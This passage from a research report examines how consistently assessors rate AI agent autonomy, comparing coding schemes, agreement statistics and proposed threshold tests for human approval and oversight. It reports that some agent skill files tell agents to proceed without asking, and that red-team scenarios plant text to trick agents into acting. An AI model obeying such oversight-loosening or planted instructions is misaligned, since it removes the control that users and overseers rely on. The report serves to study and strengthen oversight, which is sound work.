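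All the judges came from one family of models, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. Naik and colleagues plan to compare the judges with human raters.

### Instructions that change oversight

An assessor who reads every setting can still miss a plain-language instruction that tells an agent when to ask for help. Sanko and Tian studied agent skills, which are reusable instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task (*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, 2026). They estimate that about one in seventeen English-language skills contains an instruction that loosens human oversight, for example by telling the agent to proceed without asking. In their hand-labelled sample, 70% of these instructions applied unconditionally.

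Some approval steps are built into the software, so an instruction alone can't remove them. Others exist only because a prompt asks the agent to check with its user, and a later instruction, such as one in a skill the agent loads, may override them. Loading such a skill wouldn't change the agent's code, so a score based only on code flags would stay the same. An assessor should therefore record which skills an agent can load and check whether software enforces each approval step.

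Classifying these instructions also takes judgment, because the same words can loosen oversight in one place and appear in a list of forbidden actions in another. Sanko and a language model each labelled 400 passages as loosening oversight, tightening it or neither, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67. Many of the disagreements arose because one coder had mistaken ordinary engineering advice or a description of a setting for an instruction about oversight.

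Sanko and Tian then revised their written rules. Coders had to decide, in order, whether a passage concerned human control, whether it told the agent to do something or only described it, and whether it left the human with more or less control. On 200 new passages, kappa rose to 0.80. Agreement on the conditions under which a loosening instruction applied rose from 0.17 to 0.75. Some of the improvement may have come from easier cases, because the two rounds used different passages. However, a further 400 passages coded under the revised rules gave similar results, with kappas of 0.82 and 0.85.

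## Classifying autonomy with ordered yes-or-no tests

Sanko and Tian's coders agreed better once their rules specified which questions to answer and in what order. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, used the same method for a whole autonomy scale. They asked professional developers at Microsoft how much of their work they would hand over to AI, and sorted 1,535 written answers from 448 of them into five levels. Agreement was about 0.93, far above the 0.64 that Cihon and colleagues got from code. But the coders were rating written statements about what people wanted, which is much easier than rating a working agent.

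### Who decides and who acts

The scale adapts one that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995.

| Level | AI's part | Who decides | Developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, none | None | Developer | Does all the work |
| L2, decision support | Suggests | Developer | Does the work, with or without the suggestion |
| L3, consensual | Acts | Developer | Must approve before anything takes effect |
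| L4, monitored | Decides and acts | AI | May veto |
| L5, full automation | Decides and acts | AI | Little or none |

L3 and L4 closely resemble the OECD's two middle levels. If the developer does nothing, the work stays paused at L3 but goes ahead at L4.

For each kind of work, developers said in the survey where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. Choudhuri and colleagues combined the two answers into a ceiling, the highest level a person would accept for a given task.

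### The nine tests

A coder first splits each answer into tasks, using a table that maps phrases such as "write code" and "programming" to a single task, coding. For each task the coder then works through nine tests and stops at the first yes.

| Test | Level if yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the developer refuse all AI for this task? | L1 |
| 2. Does the developer refuse it but allow suggestions in limited cases? | L1–L2 |
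| 3. Does the AI only suggest, without acting or producing anything? | L2 |
| 4. Does the AI produce something that the developer will extend? | L2–L3 |
| 5. Must the developer approve before the AI proceeds? | L3 |
| 6. Does the AI act, with no mention of approval or a veto? | L3–L4 |
| 7. Does the AI act by default, while the developer keeps a veto? | L4 |
| 8. Does the AI act while a person only monitors it? | L4–L5 |
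| 9. Does the AI act with no human control? | L5 |

A second table lists the phrases that count as a refusal, an approval, a veto and so on. The restrictive tests come first, so an answer is classified as L3 if it calls for full automation in one sentence and requires approval in the next.

Four of the tests lead to an in-between label, and about 8% of the answers received one. These labels are more informative than a range such as the AI Agent Index's L1–L4 for Claude Code, because each corresponds to a specific fact missing from the answer. For example, an answer labeled L3–L4 lets the AI act but doesn't specify whether the developer has to approve.

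In their summary figures, Choudhuri and colleagues counted each answer that fell between two levels at the lower one, which put 74% of answers at L3 or below, 10% at L4 and 16% at L5. If every in-between answer was an L3–L4 that belonged at L4, the 74% would fall to about 66%. In their main statistical model, they instead treated such an answer as lying somewhere between the two levels.

The tests are in the wrong order, at least as printed in the paper. For example, a coder who applied them literally to the answer "AI should deploy the build with nobody involved" would stop at test 6 and label it L3–L4, because the AI acts and the answer mentions neither approval nor a veto. Tests 8 and 9 would never apply to any answer. Since 16% of the answers were labeled L5, the coders must have understood test 6 to cover only answers that don't mention human control. That was surely the intent, and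 moving test 6 to the end of the list would fix the problem.

Choudhuri and colleagues also argue that letting AI act (crossing from L2 to L3) and letting it decide (crossing from L3 to L4) are separate choices with separate causes. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act, and those who identified with the task were less likely to let it decide. This is weak evidence because the odds ratios for accountability were 0.82 at the first boundary and 0.91 at the second, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals.

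### An invented answer

Suppose a developer writes, "I'd like AI to refactor old modules and fix routine bugs." When asked what AI should not handle, the developer answers, "No bug fix should go in before I've approved it."

The answer covers two tasks, so the coder labels it twice:

- **Bug fixing.** The developer doesn't refuse AI, wants more than suggestions, and isn't asking for something to build on, so the first four tests get a no. The developer must approve each fix, so test 5 gets a yes and the label is L3.
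- **Refactoring.** The first five tests get a no, because the demand for approval mentions only bug fixes. The AI acts and the answer doesn't mention any control over refactoring, so test 6 gives L3–L4.

Under the rules, a coder cannot assume that someone this careful about bug fixes would also want to approve a refactoring, so two coders who follow them will both write L3–L4. If the developer had added "I can always roll a refactoring back", test 7 would have given L4.

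Splitting the answer into tasks also affects the classification, because a coder who labelled the answer as a whole would have reached the demand for approval first and recorded L3 for everything.

### Agreement on 67 sets of answers

Two researchers checked the method by independently re-coding the answers of 67 randomly chosen respondents. One had played no part in developing the algorithm. The third rater was a group of three language models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), which Choudhuri and colleagues call an AI council. Each model applied the algorithm without seeing the others' labels, and the majority label became the council's rating.

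Kappa was 0.94 between the two researchers, and 0.95 and 0.92 between each of them and the council. Krippendorff's alpha for agreement across all three was 0.93.

The kappas use quadratic weights, so confusing L3 with L4 costs a sixteenth as much as confusing L1 with L5. A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Quadratic-weighted kappa is

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the mean squared difference between two raters' levels and $D_e$ is the difference expected by chance. Suppose the answers were spread 15%, 25%, 34%, 10% and 16% across the five levels, which fits the published totals. Then $D_e$ is about 3.15, and a kappa of 0.94 leaves room for a $D_o$ of 0.19. If every disagreement was by one level, the researchers could have disagreed on 19% of the answers, and their unweighted kappa would have been about 0.75. That is still good agreement, but much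 less of an improvement on 0.64.

Choudhuri and colleagues also left out the material that was hardest to code. They excluded 412 of the 860 people who had passed every other check, because their answers had no substance, such as "n/a" or "idk". This was reasonable, since nobody can code "idk", but a risk assessor can't leave out an agent because its documentation doesn't mention approvals.

Choudhuri and colleagues drafted their tables of phrases from pilot answers and finalised them on the full set of responses, including the 67 they used to measure agreement. This gave the tables an advantage, because new answers with unfamiliar wording would probably be harder to code. Sanko and Tian, by contrast, tested their revised rules on new passages.

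The biggest difference from risk assessment is that the answers describe what people want. The coders all classified the same few sentences and didn't have to find a setting, read a log or decide whether to trust a developer's claim. People also don't necessarily do what they say they want. A developer could sincerely write that AI must never deploy code without approval, then turn approvals off. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* found that stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved people stayed while working with an agent.

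Written rules can also leave the boundary between two categories unclear. In *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (2026), two lecturers coded how much of the thinking students kept for themselves when prompting an AI. They agreed on 87.4% of 261 prompts, and 30 of their 33 disagreements were between the same two categories. The first lecturer chose the higher category in 29 of those 30. These prompts asked the AI to design something from the student's own requirements. One lecturer saw this as exploring a design, and the other saw it as ordering a product to specification. A rule for that single case could have raised agreement to nearly 99%. An overall kappa wouldn't show that the disagreements were concentrated at one boundary, so it helps to publish which levels the raters confused.

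### A test for every level, but one rater

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) applies threshold tests to actual systems. The scale has seven dimensions, including memory, tool use and goal setting. Each dimension has five levels with one test per level, for a total of 35 tests. A system with no capability on a dimension gets 0.

Presgraves measures self-direction, the extent to which a system starts things nobody asked for. This is different from working without oversight. The invoice payer from the first section runs without oversight but only follows a rule, so it would be at level 2 at most.

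Each dimension gets two scores. The Active score covers what a system does while a user is engaged with it, and the Ambient score covers what it does while idle. To reach level 4 on the Ambient score, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test by continuing to produce its own activity without user prompts, scheduled jobs or outside events.

| System | Active average | Ambient average |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, a companion system | 3.71 | 3.86 |
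| Hermes Agent | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

The general pattern is believable. Claude Code does a lot by itself once someone gives it a task, but when idle it does only what a user has scheduled.

Airi's lead is much less secure. Presgraves developed Airi and rated all six systems alone. The Airi rating draws on about eleven months of use, while the other five ratings rest on public documentation and observed product behaviour as of May 2026. Presgraves discloses all this and acknowledges that agreement between raters is unknown.

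Airi wakes up on a timer, so its Ambient score also depends on a debatable distinction between two uses of timers. Presgraves counts a timer as a schedule, worth level 2, if it makes the resulting activity predictable. If the timer only gives the system a chance to compute, and the system's internal state determines what it then does, the activity can count as self-directed. Presgraves concedes that a rater who rejected this distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's Ambient 4s, its average would fall from 3.86 to 2.14, not far above Hermes Agent's.

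Some other ratings don't seem to follow the tests. To reach level 4 for dealing with the environment, a system must monitor its surroundings and act on them "without task prompts". Claude Code got an Active 4 for handling files, running code and directing other agents, but it does all of these because someone gave it a task. Presgraves admits that several Active 4s rest on judgment. A second rater who took the wording literally would probably have given Claude Code a 3, for choosing tools to suit a task.

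### Nine people rating their own project

*ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026), the technical report on a small open language model, publishes every rating from nine core contributors, who each rated how autonomously AI agents could handle eleven model-development tasks. At L2, the AI runs procedures that people have defined. At L3, it adapts them but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4, it plans and carries out the work within objectives that people set, and at L5 it also chooses the objectives. The rubric also describes each level for each of the eleven tasks.

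| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Team's final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
| Model architecture | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Learning algorithms | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Experiments and monitoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Operator design | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
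| Training and inference framework | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Resource platform | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |

Raw agreement on these 99 ratings was 53%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31, or 0.46 with quadratic weights, about half of what Choudhuri and colleagues report. The contributors broadly agreed that AI was more autonomous in running experiments than in designing the model. They disagreed most widely about data acquisition and model evaluation, where ratings ranged from L1 to L4.

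The team settled the final levels by consensus, which hides much of the contributors' disagreement. It put data acquisition at L3, a level none of the nine had chosen. It also put three other tasks at L3, although most contributors had chosen L4. For one of them, model evaluation, one contributor thought AI only assisted and seven thought it worked independently. *ZGCM-1* rightly calls the ratings "contributor judgments, not standardized measurements".

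Some of the disagreement comes from the rubric. Suppose an agent finds and adds new data sources by itself but must ask a person before spending money. Adding sources by itself fits L4, but having to ask fits L3. The descriptions have no order of precedence, so each contributor had to decide which part mattered more. With Choudhuri and colleagues' tests, the coder would check for required approval first and stop at L3.

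The contributors may also have been rating different things. The question was how much responsibility agents *can* take on, and one person may have rated the agents they used every day while another rated what agents could do if allowed. Their experience of each task presumably differed too, since people on a project like this tend to specialise.

### A reliability study that nobody has run

None of these three efforts had independent raters apply threshold tests to the same working systems. Naik and colleagues have designed a study of their *AgentStripes* levels that would come close to this. At least two human experts who had not helped develop the method would rate each agent without seeing the AI judges' ratings. The AI judges would come from at least two companies. The researchers would draw the agents from a defined list of public projects and fix all the rules before any rating began.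 The study would measure agreement on the individual ratings, pass-or-fail requirements and final levels.

It would also test validity, for instance by checking whether agents that fail the safety requirements commit more violations when testers attack them. Another hypothesis, which seems likely, is that raters agree more after watching an agent run than when they have only its code and documentation. Confirming it would help people decide what evidence to collect for an autonomy rating. But the levels measure engineering maturity, so even excellent results would not show that people can rate autonomy reliably.

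The first application of *AgentStripes* showed that autonomy levels can depend heavily on how missing evidence is treated. For 12 of the 30 agents, the AI judges didn't have enough evidence to settle the level. In those cases, the rules give a range and use its lower end as the headline level. When Naik and colleagues recalculated the levels by ignoring whatever the judges could not check, 11 headline levels changed, though every underlying rating stayed the same.

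### Tests that evidence can answer

Naik and colleagues also provide the best example of an answerable test. To show that an agent's consequential actions are under control, an assessor runs the agent in scenarios that together reach every tool with consequential effects. Some scenarios include planted text meant to trick the agent into acting. The assessor runs each scenario at least five times, and the agent fails if a single action goes through without the approval or other constraint that its developer claims.

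Two assessors with the same logs should reach the same answer, because the test specifies what to run, how often, and what counts as a failure. Someone still has to decide which tools are consequential, and the annotators in *DelegationBench* often disagreed about this, so the assessor should list those tools before the run. An autonomy test would also have to drop the words "or other constraint", because an agent that can spend up to $50 without asking is under a constraint even though nobody approves its purchases. No one has yet tried the test on a real agent to this standard.

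Presgraves's level 4 test for cognitive autonomy is a bad example. A system passes if it "generates spontaneous, unprompted outputs derived from internal state rather than external triggers", but an assessor can see that a message arrived unprompted, not what it was derived from. The Idle-Gap Test is better because the assessor removes the triggers and watches. However, it doesn't specify how long to watch, and Airi's result depends on whether the timer counts as a trigger. Switching off the timer too would make the test easy to apply but useless, since almost any program would then stop.

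For risk assessment, a better test would be to leave the timer on and check the logs for a fixed period, such as a week, for sent messages or file changes that no person had requested or approved. This test doesn't require a theory of where the system's ideas come from.

Some questions also need "not applicable" as an answer. Under the first *AgentStripes* rules, an agent that could take no consequential actions received credit for controlling them, and Naik and colleagues plan to correct this. An autonomy scale could have the same flaw. For a chatbot that takes no actions, the answer to "Does a person approve every action?" is trivially yes, and a careless assessor could record the chatbot as closely supervised.

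An assessor also needs a way to record that there isn't enough evidence to choose between two levels, as Choudhuri and colleagues do with the label L3–L4. Their survey was anonymous, so they couldn't ask a developer what an answer had meant. Someone rating a working agent can check its approval setting and replace L3–L4 with L3 or L4.

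## What autonomy criteria must contain

The seven cases so far differ in almost everything that affects agreement, including what people rated, how much they could find out about it, and how they chose a level.

| Case | Thing rated | Raters and their evidence | How a rater chooses a level | Agreement on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aiken's experiment and the OECD's survey | AI systems, such as a credit scorer | Members of the public, from a short description | Short definitions | At best, 2 of 8 systems passed the 65% line at the experts' level; 56% average consistency in the OECD's survey |
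| Anthropic's 1-to-10 scores | Single actions by agents | Claude, from the surrounding context | General judgment between two described extremes | No figure for the scores |
| Company policies and the EU AI Act | Models, or a company's pace of research | Company staff, METR and regulators, partly from private data | A numerical threshold in Anthropic's policy; no test in the Act | No figure; assessors gave different answers in 2026 |
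| The five user roles of Feng and colleagues, in the AI Agent Index | 30 products | Seven of the Index's authors, mostly from public documents | Descriptions of the user's role | No separate figure |
| SAE J3016 | One driving feature in use | The manufacturer, from its own design | Five ordered questions | No figure; ratings of one Tesla system split between Levels 2 and 4 |
| Cihon and colleagues' code inspection | Ten open-source applications | Three researchers, from source code | Code flags for five attributes | Fleiss' kappa 0.64 overall, 0.30 to 0.67 by attribute |
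| Choudhuri and colleagues' ordered tests | Developers' written answers | Two researchers and a group of AI models, from the answers | Nine ordered yes-or-no tests | Weighted kappa 0.92 to 0.95 |

### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

Only three of the seven cases have an agreement figure for autonomy. Ordered tests may well work better than code flags, and code flags better than short definitions, but these figures can't establish that ranking.

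Aiken and the OECD counted how many people chose the same level, without correcting for chance. Suppose that 65% of people choose the most popular of three levels for every system, and that the three levels are equally common overall. Kappa, which makes that correction, would then be about 0.23 to 0.32. Every system would have passed Aiken's test for consistency, but kappa would be less than half the value Cihon and colleagues report.

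The figures from Cihon and Choudhuri are both corrected for chance, but only Choudhuri's kappas are weighted. Weighting alone raised kappa from 0.31 to 0.46 for the nine contributors who rated their own model-development project.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) recommends measuring agreement with Fleiss' kappa when there are three or more raters and the categories have no order. For ordered levels, it recommends a version of Krippendorff's alpha that takes the order into account. By these rules, Choudhuri and colleagues' weighted kappas suit their scale, but Cihon and colleagues' agreement score of 0.64 does not suit theirs because it ignores the order of the levels. Recalculating that score could make it higher or lower, depending on how the raters disagreed.

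How often raters agree also depends on what they have to decide. Caban and three AI models answered the same questions about 55 papers, most of them on evaluating AI agents. Alpha across the four raters was 0.834 for which agreement statistic a paper reported, but only 0.536 for whether that statistic suited the paper's design. The raters and papers were the same, so the question must account for most of the gap. Similarly, Choudhuri and colleagues' coders only had to interpret a few sentences, while Cihon and colleagues' raters had to search an application's code for anything that might let it act.

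Caban's result is a good reason to ask assessors about documented facts, but a question that sounds factual can still produce poor agreement. The lowest alpha, 0.371, was for how many raters a study had used and whether they stayed the same throughout, presumably because a reader has to piece this together from several passages. "Does a person approve every action?" could be just as hard to answer for an agent whose tools each have their own settings.

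### Eight required parts

Assessors disagree because they define autonomy differently, draw boundaries in different places, rate different units or use different evidence. Written criteria need to address each of these causes and include a way to show how much disagreement remains.

| Part | Disagreement it addresses |
|---|---|
| A stated definition of autonomy | Meaning |
| A unit of assessment, with its configuration | Unit |
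| A version date and triggers for re-rating | Unit, because systems and criteria change |
| Threshold tests on observable facts | Boundaries |
| Practice cases with agreed answers | Boundaries |
| A rule on which evidence counts | Evidence |
| A rule for missing information and for products that span levels | Evidence and unit |
| A published agreement figure | Whatever disagreement remains |

The definition has to settle whether autonomy means what a system could do alone or what it does without someone's approval. It should also specify that the approver must be human. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI agent, so an agent could be at the lowest autonomy level on their scale because a second agent approves everything it does. That is reasonable for describing how agents work together, but for a risk assessor who wants to know whether a human can prevent a mistake,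 the two agents are unsupervised.

Autonomy criteria must define each level, because the same level number can mean different things in different industries. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues compare industry scales in *INSYTE*, a framework for classifying AI systems. A Level 3 car has a person ready to take over, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not.

Each assessment should cover one configuration, with its model, tools, permissions, approval settings and any instruction files it can load. The criteria must also define what counts as part of the system. One person who tried out INSYTE asked whether the user of a clinical decision-support tool is part of the system. The answer could move the rating from one end of the scale to the other, because the tool only gives advice if the doctor is outside the system, but a system that includes the doctor treats patients without anyone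 outside it approving the treatment.

A rating needs a date and the version of the criteria used, because both the agent and the rules can change. On the OECD's scale, a system that only makes recommendations had "medium" autonomy in the version Aiken tested but has none in the published version. A new model, tool, permission or approval setting should trigger a new rating.

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, describe how lenders introduced some credit-scoring algorithms as decision support, but the algorithms came to make the decisions in practice as human reviewers increasingly deferred to them. This change is harder to notice because the software and its settings could have stayed the same. For medical AI, Engin and Hand suggest regular audits of how often doctors override the system.

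A company could, for example, set a trigger that activates if the share of recommendations reviewers reject falls from one in 20 to one in 500 from one year to the next. The trigger should prompt a check, not an automatic move to a higher level, since the recommendations may have improved.

Threshold tests should avoid words like "occasional", which different assessors will interpret differently. On INSYTE's scale for independence from human intervention, a Level 2 system needs occasional intervention to work optimally, and a Level 4 system needs only occasional intervention even when it runs for a long time. INSYTE's oversight scale is easier to apply. At Level 3 a person assesses the system after each mission, and at Level 5 people audit it only to investigate accidents and incidents. An assessor can check either against the organisation's records.

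Practice cases help with situations that the wording of a test didn't anticipate. Suppose an engineer clicks "approve" once and a script then runs thirty commands. Did a person approve every action? A sensible answer would be yes only if the engineer could read the commands before clicking. The criteria should include this case and its answer so that assessors don't each invent their own.

The evidence that examples help is encouraging but limited. Four of the seven people who tried the first version of INSYTE found the process acceptably easy. After Porter and colleagues clarified the levels and added more varied examples, all nine people in a second group did. But the groups were small and made up of different people, and finding the process easy does not mean that people would assign the same levels. Porter and colleagues also warn that people may rely too heavily on examples, so practice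 cases should concentrate on the boundaries between levels.

The evidence rule must set out which sources an assessor should trust when they conflict. It could reasonably rank logs and enforced settings above documentation, and documentation above marketing. As Cihon and colleagues point out, code inspection can miss how an agent responds to its user in real time, while a test run may never reach a rarely used tool. An assessor who has both code and logs should use the code to find out what the agent can do without approval and the logs to find out what it has done.

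Assessors should also record the setting or passage behind each answer. Caban asked the AI raters to quote the sentence that supported each answer, then checked the quotations with a program. For the three kinds of question Caban reports, 8% to 10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper. Without the quotations, these answers would have looked as well supported as the rest.

When the evidence can't settle a test, the assessor should give the range of possible levels and name the missing fact. Choudhuri and colleagues used the lower level in their summary figures, a cautious way to estimate how much autonomy developers would accept. In a risk assessment, however, the cautious choice is the higher level, and the company should use the safeguards for that level until someone finds the missing fact. This also gives the AI system's developer a reason to disclose it.

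If a product spans levels because of its settings rather than missing information, each configuration should have its own rating. The assessment should also state which configuration is the default and who can change it.

The last part is an agreement figure from independent raters who applied the criteria to real systems. Of the 55 papers in Caban's survey, which was not a random sample, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance. One of the others called an alpha of 0.585 "decent" without giving a standard.

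Caban proposes minimum values for alpha that rise with the consequences of the score: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides whether someone may deploy a system or has complied with a rule. The 0.67 comes from guidance by Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, and the other two are Caban's own. Cihon and colleagues' overall kappa of 0.64 would narrowly miss even the lowest minimum, assuming alpha would be close to kappa. A minimum should also apply to each attribute separately, because the overall figure can be acceptable even when one attribute is as low as their 0.30 for actions.

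### Five illustrative tests

The following tests are invented to illustrate how these parts fit together. Nobody has measured how well assessors agree when using them. An "action" here means changing something outside the conversation or sending information out of it, such as editing a file, making a payment or searching the web. The assessor applies the tests in order and stops at the first answer that determines a level.

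| Test | Level |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent act outside the conversation? | If no, Level 0 |
| 2. Does every action wait until a person approves it? | If yes, Level 1 |
| 3. Do only the actions on a fixed list wait? | If yes, Level 2 |
| 4. Can a person stop the agent mid-task? | If no, Level 5 |
| 5. Does it start tasks unasked? | If no, Level 3; if yes, Level 4 |

Some rules about the answers are also necessary:

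- An action waits for approval only if it stays paused until a human answers. If the agent goes ahead after thirty seconds of silence, the answer to test 2 is no.
- Software must enforce the list in test 3. An agent that decides for itself what is important enough to ask about gets a no, because an assessor can't tell in advance which actions will wait.
- For test 4, the assessor starts a long task and tries to stop it.
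- A task counts as unasked in test 5 if a schedule or an event starts it, even if a person set up the schedule. The logs should show what started each run.

Suppose a coding agent has three modes. In plan mode it can read the project's files and propose changes, but it can't edit anything, run commands or use the internet. In the second mode it can do all of these, but each action needs approval. In the third it can do the same things with automatic approval.

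| | Plan mode | Per-action approval | Auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts outside the conversation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Every action waits? | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| 3. Only listed actions wait? | Not applicable | No | No |
| 4. A person can stop it mid-task? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Starts tasks unasked? | No | No | No |
| **Level** | **0** | **1** | **3** |
| Permitted actions | Read project files | Edit files, run commands, use the internet | Edit files, run commands, use the internet |
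| Environment | Engineer's laptop | Engineer's laptop | Engineer's laptop |

A company that requires approval for every action, and prevents employees from changing that setting, can treat the agent as Level 1. If any employee can switch to auto-approval, the company should prepare for Level 3, whatever the default is. An engineer who tells the agent to stop asking about one command moves it from Level 1 to Level 2, because a list now determines which actions need approval.

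The same tests put the two systems from the first section in a sensible order. The programming agent that needs approval for every command is Level 1, however capable it is. The invoice payer starts a payment for each new invoice without anyone requesting it, so it is Level 4 if someone can halt it partway through a batch.

Permitted actions and environment have their own rows because the level doesn't depend on them. Suppose a second company runs the same agent with auto-approval in an isolated container that holds a copy of the code and no passwords. This deployment is also Level 3, but the worst likely result is a ruined copy. On the engineer's laptop, the agent might be able to delete a live database.

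Feng and colleagues make much the same distinction. They treat asking for approval as part of autonomy, and the ability to change an environment with tools as part of "agency". Cihon and colleagues similarly separate impact from oversight.

The tests have at least one obvious flaw. A tool that takes two seconds to send a single email on request would be Level 5 if it sends without approval, because nobody could stop it in time. Applying test 4 only to tasks with more than one action would fix this. There are probably other flaws that would show up only when several people tried the tests on the same agents.

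### One level or a profile

The main argument for giving each task a single autonomy level is that it makes tasks as different as mentoring and bug fixing comparable. Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single scale for this reason, after considering separate ratings for the stages of each task, such as gathering information and making the decision.

A single level also keeps rules simple. If a company requires an engineer on call for every agent at Level 3 or above, everyone can see which agents the rule covers. Aiken gives three drawbacks of adding dimensions to a framework: it becomes longer and more complex, assessors need technical information that is often proprietary, and systems become harder to compare.

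Engin and Hand argue that fixed categories, including levels of autonomy, are no longer enough on their own. They propose tracking three dimensions over time: who makes the final decision, how far the system runs without human intervention, and who is responsible for the outcome. One of their examples is a financial algorithm that runs with little intervention but only flags possible fraud for a person to review. If the bank lets it decline transactions automatically, the algorithm runs as independently as before but has far more authority. A scale that grades only how independently a system runs would rate the algorithm the same before and after the change.

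Different people need different information about an AI system. A lawyer may mainly want to know who is responsible when something goes wrong, while an engineer may care more about how independently the system runs. A single label combines these concerns and can hide the one that matters to a particular reader.

Engin and Hand criticize fixed levels of autonomy, but they still consider categories essential for making decisions. They compare their approach to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight and then divide into categories at 25 and 30. The measurements are continuous, and people can move the cut-offs as circumstances change. This is a good model for autonomy if someone can measure its dimensions. Doctors can weigh a patient, but there is no equivalent way to measure decision authority. Engin and Hand acknowledge that they have not solved this problem, so their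 criticism of fixed levels is more convincing than their replacement.

INSYTE goes further than Engin and Hand by describing each level of each dimension. It rates a system from 0 to 5 on eight dimensions and displays the result on a radar chart:

- how little of the system's behaviour its designers specified, and how well it adapts to change
- how many kinds of task it performs, and how complex they are
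- how varied its environment is, and how quickly that environment changes
- how far it works without human intervention, and how far without human monitoring

Porter and colleagues argue that a single autonomy level can make a system look safer than it is. Someone might dismiss a system as "just" Level 2 without noticing that it operates in a rapidly changing environment. They also separate intervention from monitoring, which is particularly useful because a system may need almost no help even when the law requires someone to watch it constantly. In a related pattern, experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt the agent more often.

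But only two of the eight dimensions measure autonomy in the sense of acting without human direction or approval. The others describe the system's design, abilities and surroundings. A risk assessor needs much of this information, but it doesn't belong in a rating of autonomy.

The evidence for INSYTE also concerns usefulness more than reliability. Sixteen people applied it to systems ranging from medical robots to air traffic control, and fifteen thought it could be useful in their work. Porter and colleagues did not test whether different people would give the same system the same profile. Several participants found it hard to choose between Levels 2 and 3 on some dimensions.

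Profiles are also much harder to rank. Eight dimensions with six levels each allow 6<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.7 million, combinations. If the levels were independent and equally common, one of two systems would be at least as high as the other on all eight dimensions only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, a person would have to decide which dimensions matter more. Real systems would be easier to rank, because a system that handles complex tasks probably also handles many kinds of task, but some pairs would still require that decision.

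A long profile also gives assessors more chances to disagree. If two people agree on each of eight dimensions 80% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical profiles only 17% of the time. But readers can see which dimensions are in dispute, so this isn't necessarily worse than disagreeing about a single level. If Cihon and colleagues had merged their five attributes into one rating, readers wouldn't have known that "actions" was the least reliable.

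The best solution seems to be publishing each level with the answers that produced it. Suppose two customer-service agents are both Level 2 because they must ask before issuing a refund. One works only when an employee gives it a task, while the other starts whenever an email arrives. This difference appears in their answers to test 5 but not in their level. A company could then use the levels to sort a long list of agents and the answers to choose safeguards, such as a limit on how many tasks an agent can start by itself in an hour.

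The profile should start with the five answers, the permitted actions and the environment. Another dimension is worth adding if it would change someone's decision and assessors can agree on it. Many proposed dimensions would probably change a decision, but hardly anyone has tested whether assessors can agree on them.

### Whether developers will design to the test

If a high autonomy level brings extra obligations, developers will try to avoid it, and sometimes the criteria are meant to encourage this. For example, a developer who gets a lower rating by making an agent ask before every payment also gives users more control.

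Under the five tests, a developer could move an agent from Level 3 to Level 2 without improving safety, for example by making it ask before one harmless action such as clearing its own temporary files. The criteria should therefore include a minimum list of actions for test 3 that covers payments, deletions, messages to outsiders and changes to the agent's own permissions.

Test 2 can be abused in a different way. An agent that asks for approval 400 times an hour gives its user nine seconds for each decision, and most users will soon stop reading the requests. Engin and Hand describe a similar problem in content moderation, where human reviewers may have to approve what the software flags but face so many opaque recommendations that their review is often superficial. The rating should state how many approvals a person handles per hour and how often they refuse. A refusal rate near zero is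 a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't prove carelessness.

The best evidence of how companies respond to autonomy levels comes from cars. Porter and colleagues report that the industry uses terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get around regulatory uncertainty over Level 3. They also cite research in which calling a Level 2 system "Autopilot" made people more confident in its safety than was justified. Tesla told California's regulator that Full Self-Driving was Level 2, while its advertising suggested that the car could drive itself. These examples suggest that companies describe the same product differently to regulators and customers, though they don't prove that companies design cars to get a particular level.

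A system can also pass a test that measures nothing useful. Caban cites a study of agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of airline-booking tasks. Before relying on autonomy tests, an assessor should try them on a few systems whose classification is obvious, including one that does nothing. Unannounced tests by independent assessors would also make cheating harder, but the assessors would need access that many developers may not want to give.

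### Whether fixed criteria will age

Questions about people's control seem to stay relevant much longer than questions about software settings. Cihon and colleagues' code flags refer to settings in AutoGen, which Microsoft was already replacing within about a year. But the OECD's current scale still uses the distinction Sheridan and Verplank drew in 1978 between acting after approval and acting unless vetoed. The tests should therefore cover control, with the relevant settings for each product listed in an appendix that is easy to update.

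Even good questions may become inadequate. Engin and Hand point out that high-frequency trading systems make decisions too quickly for people to intervene meaningfully. An agent that makes 1,000 trades a second passes test 4 because a person can stop it mid-task, but it makes 2,000 trades if that person takes two seconds to act. A later version of the test might measure how many actions the agent can take before someone can stop it. Groups of agents that negotiate with one another are even harder to classify, because there may be no single agent responsible for the outcome.

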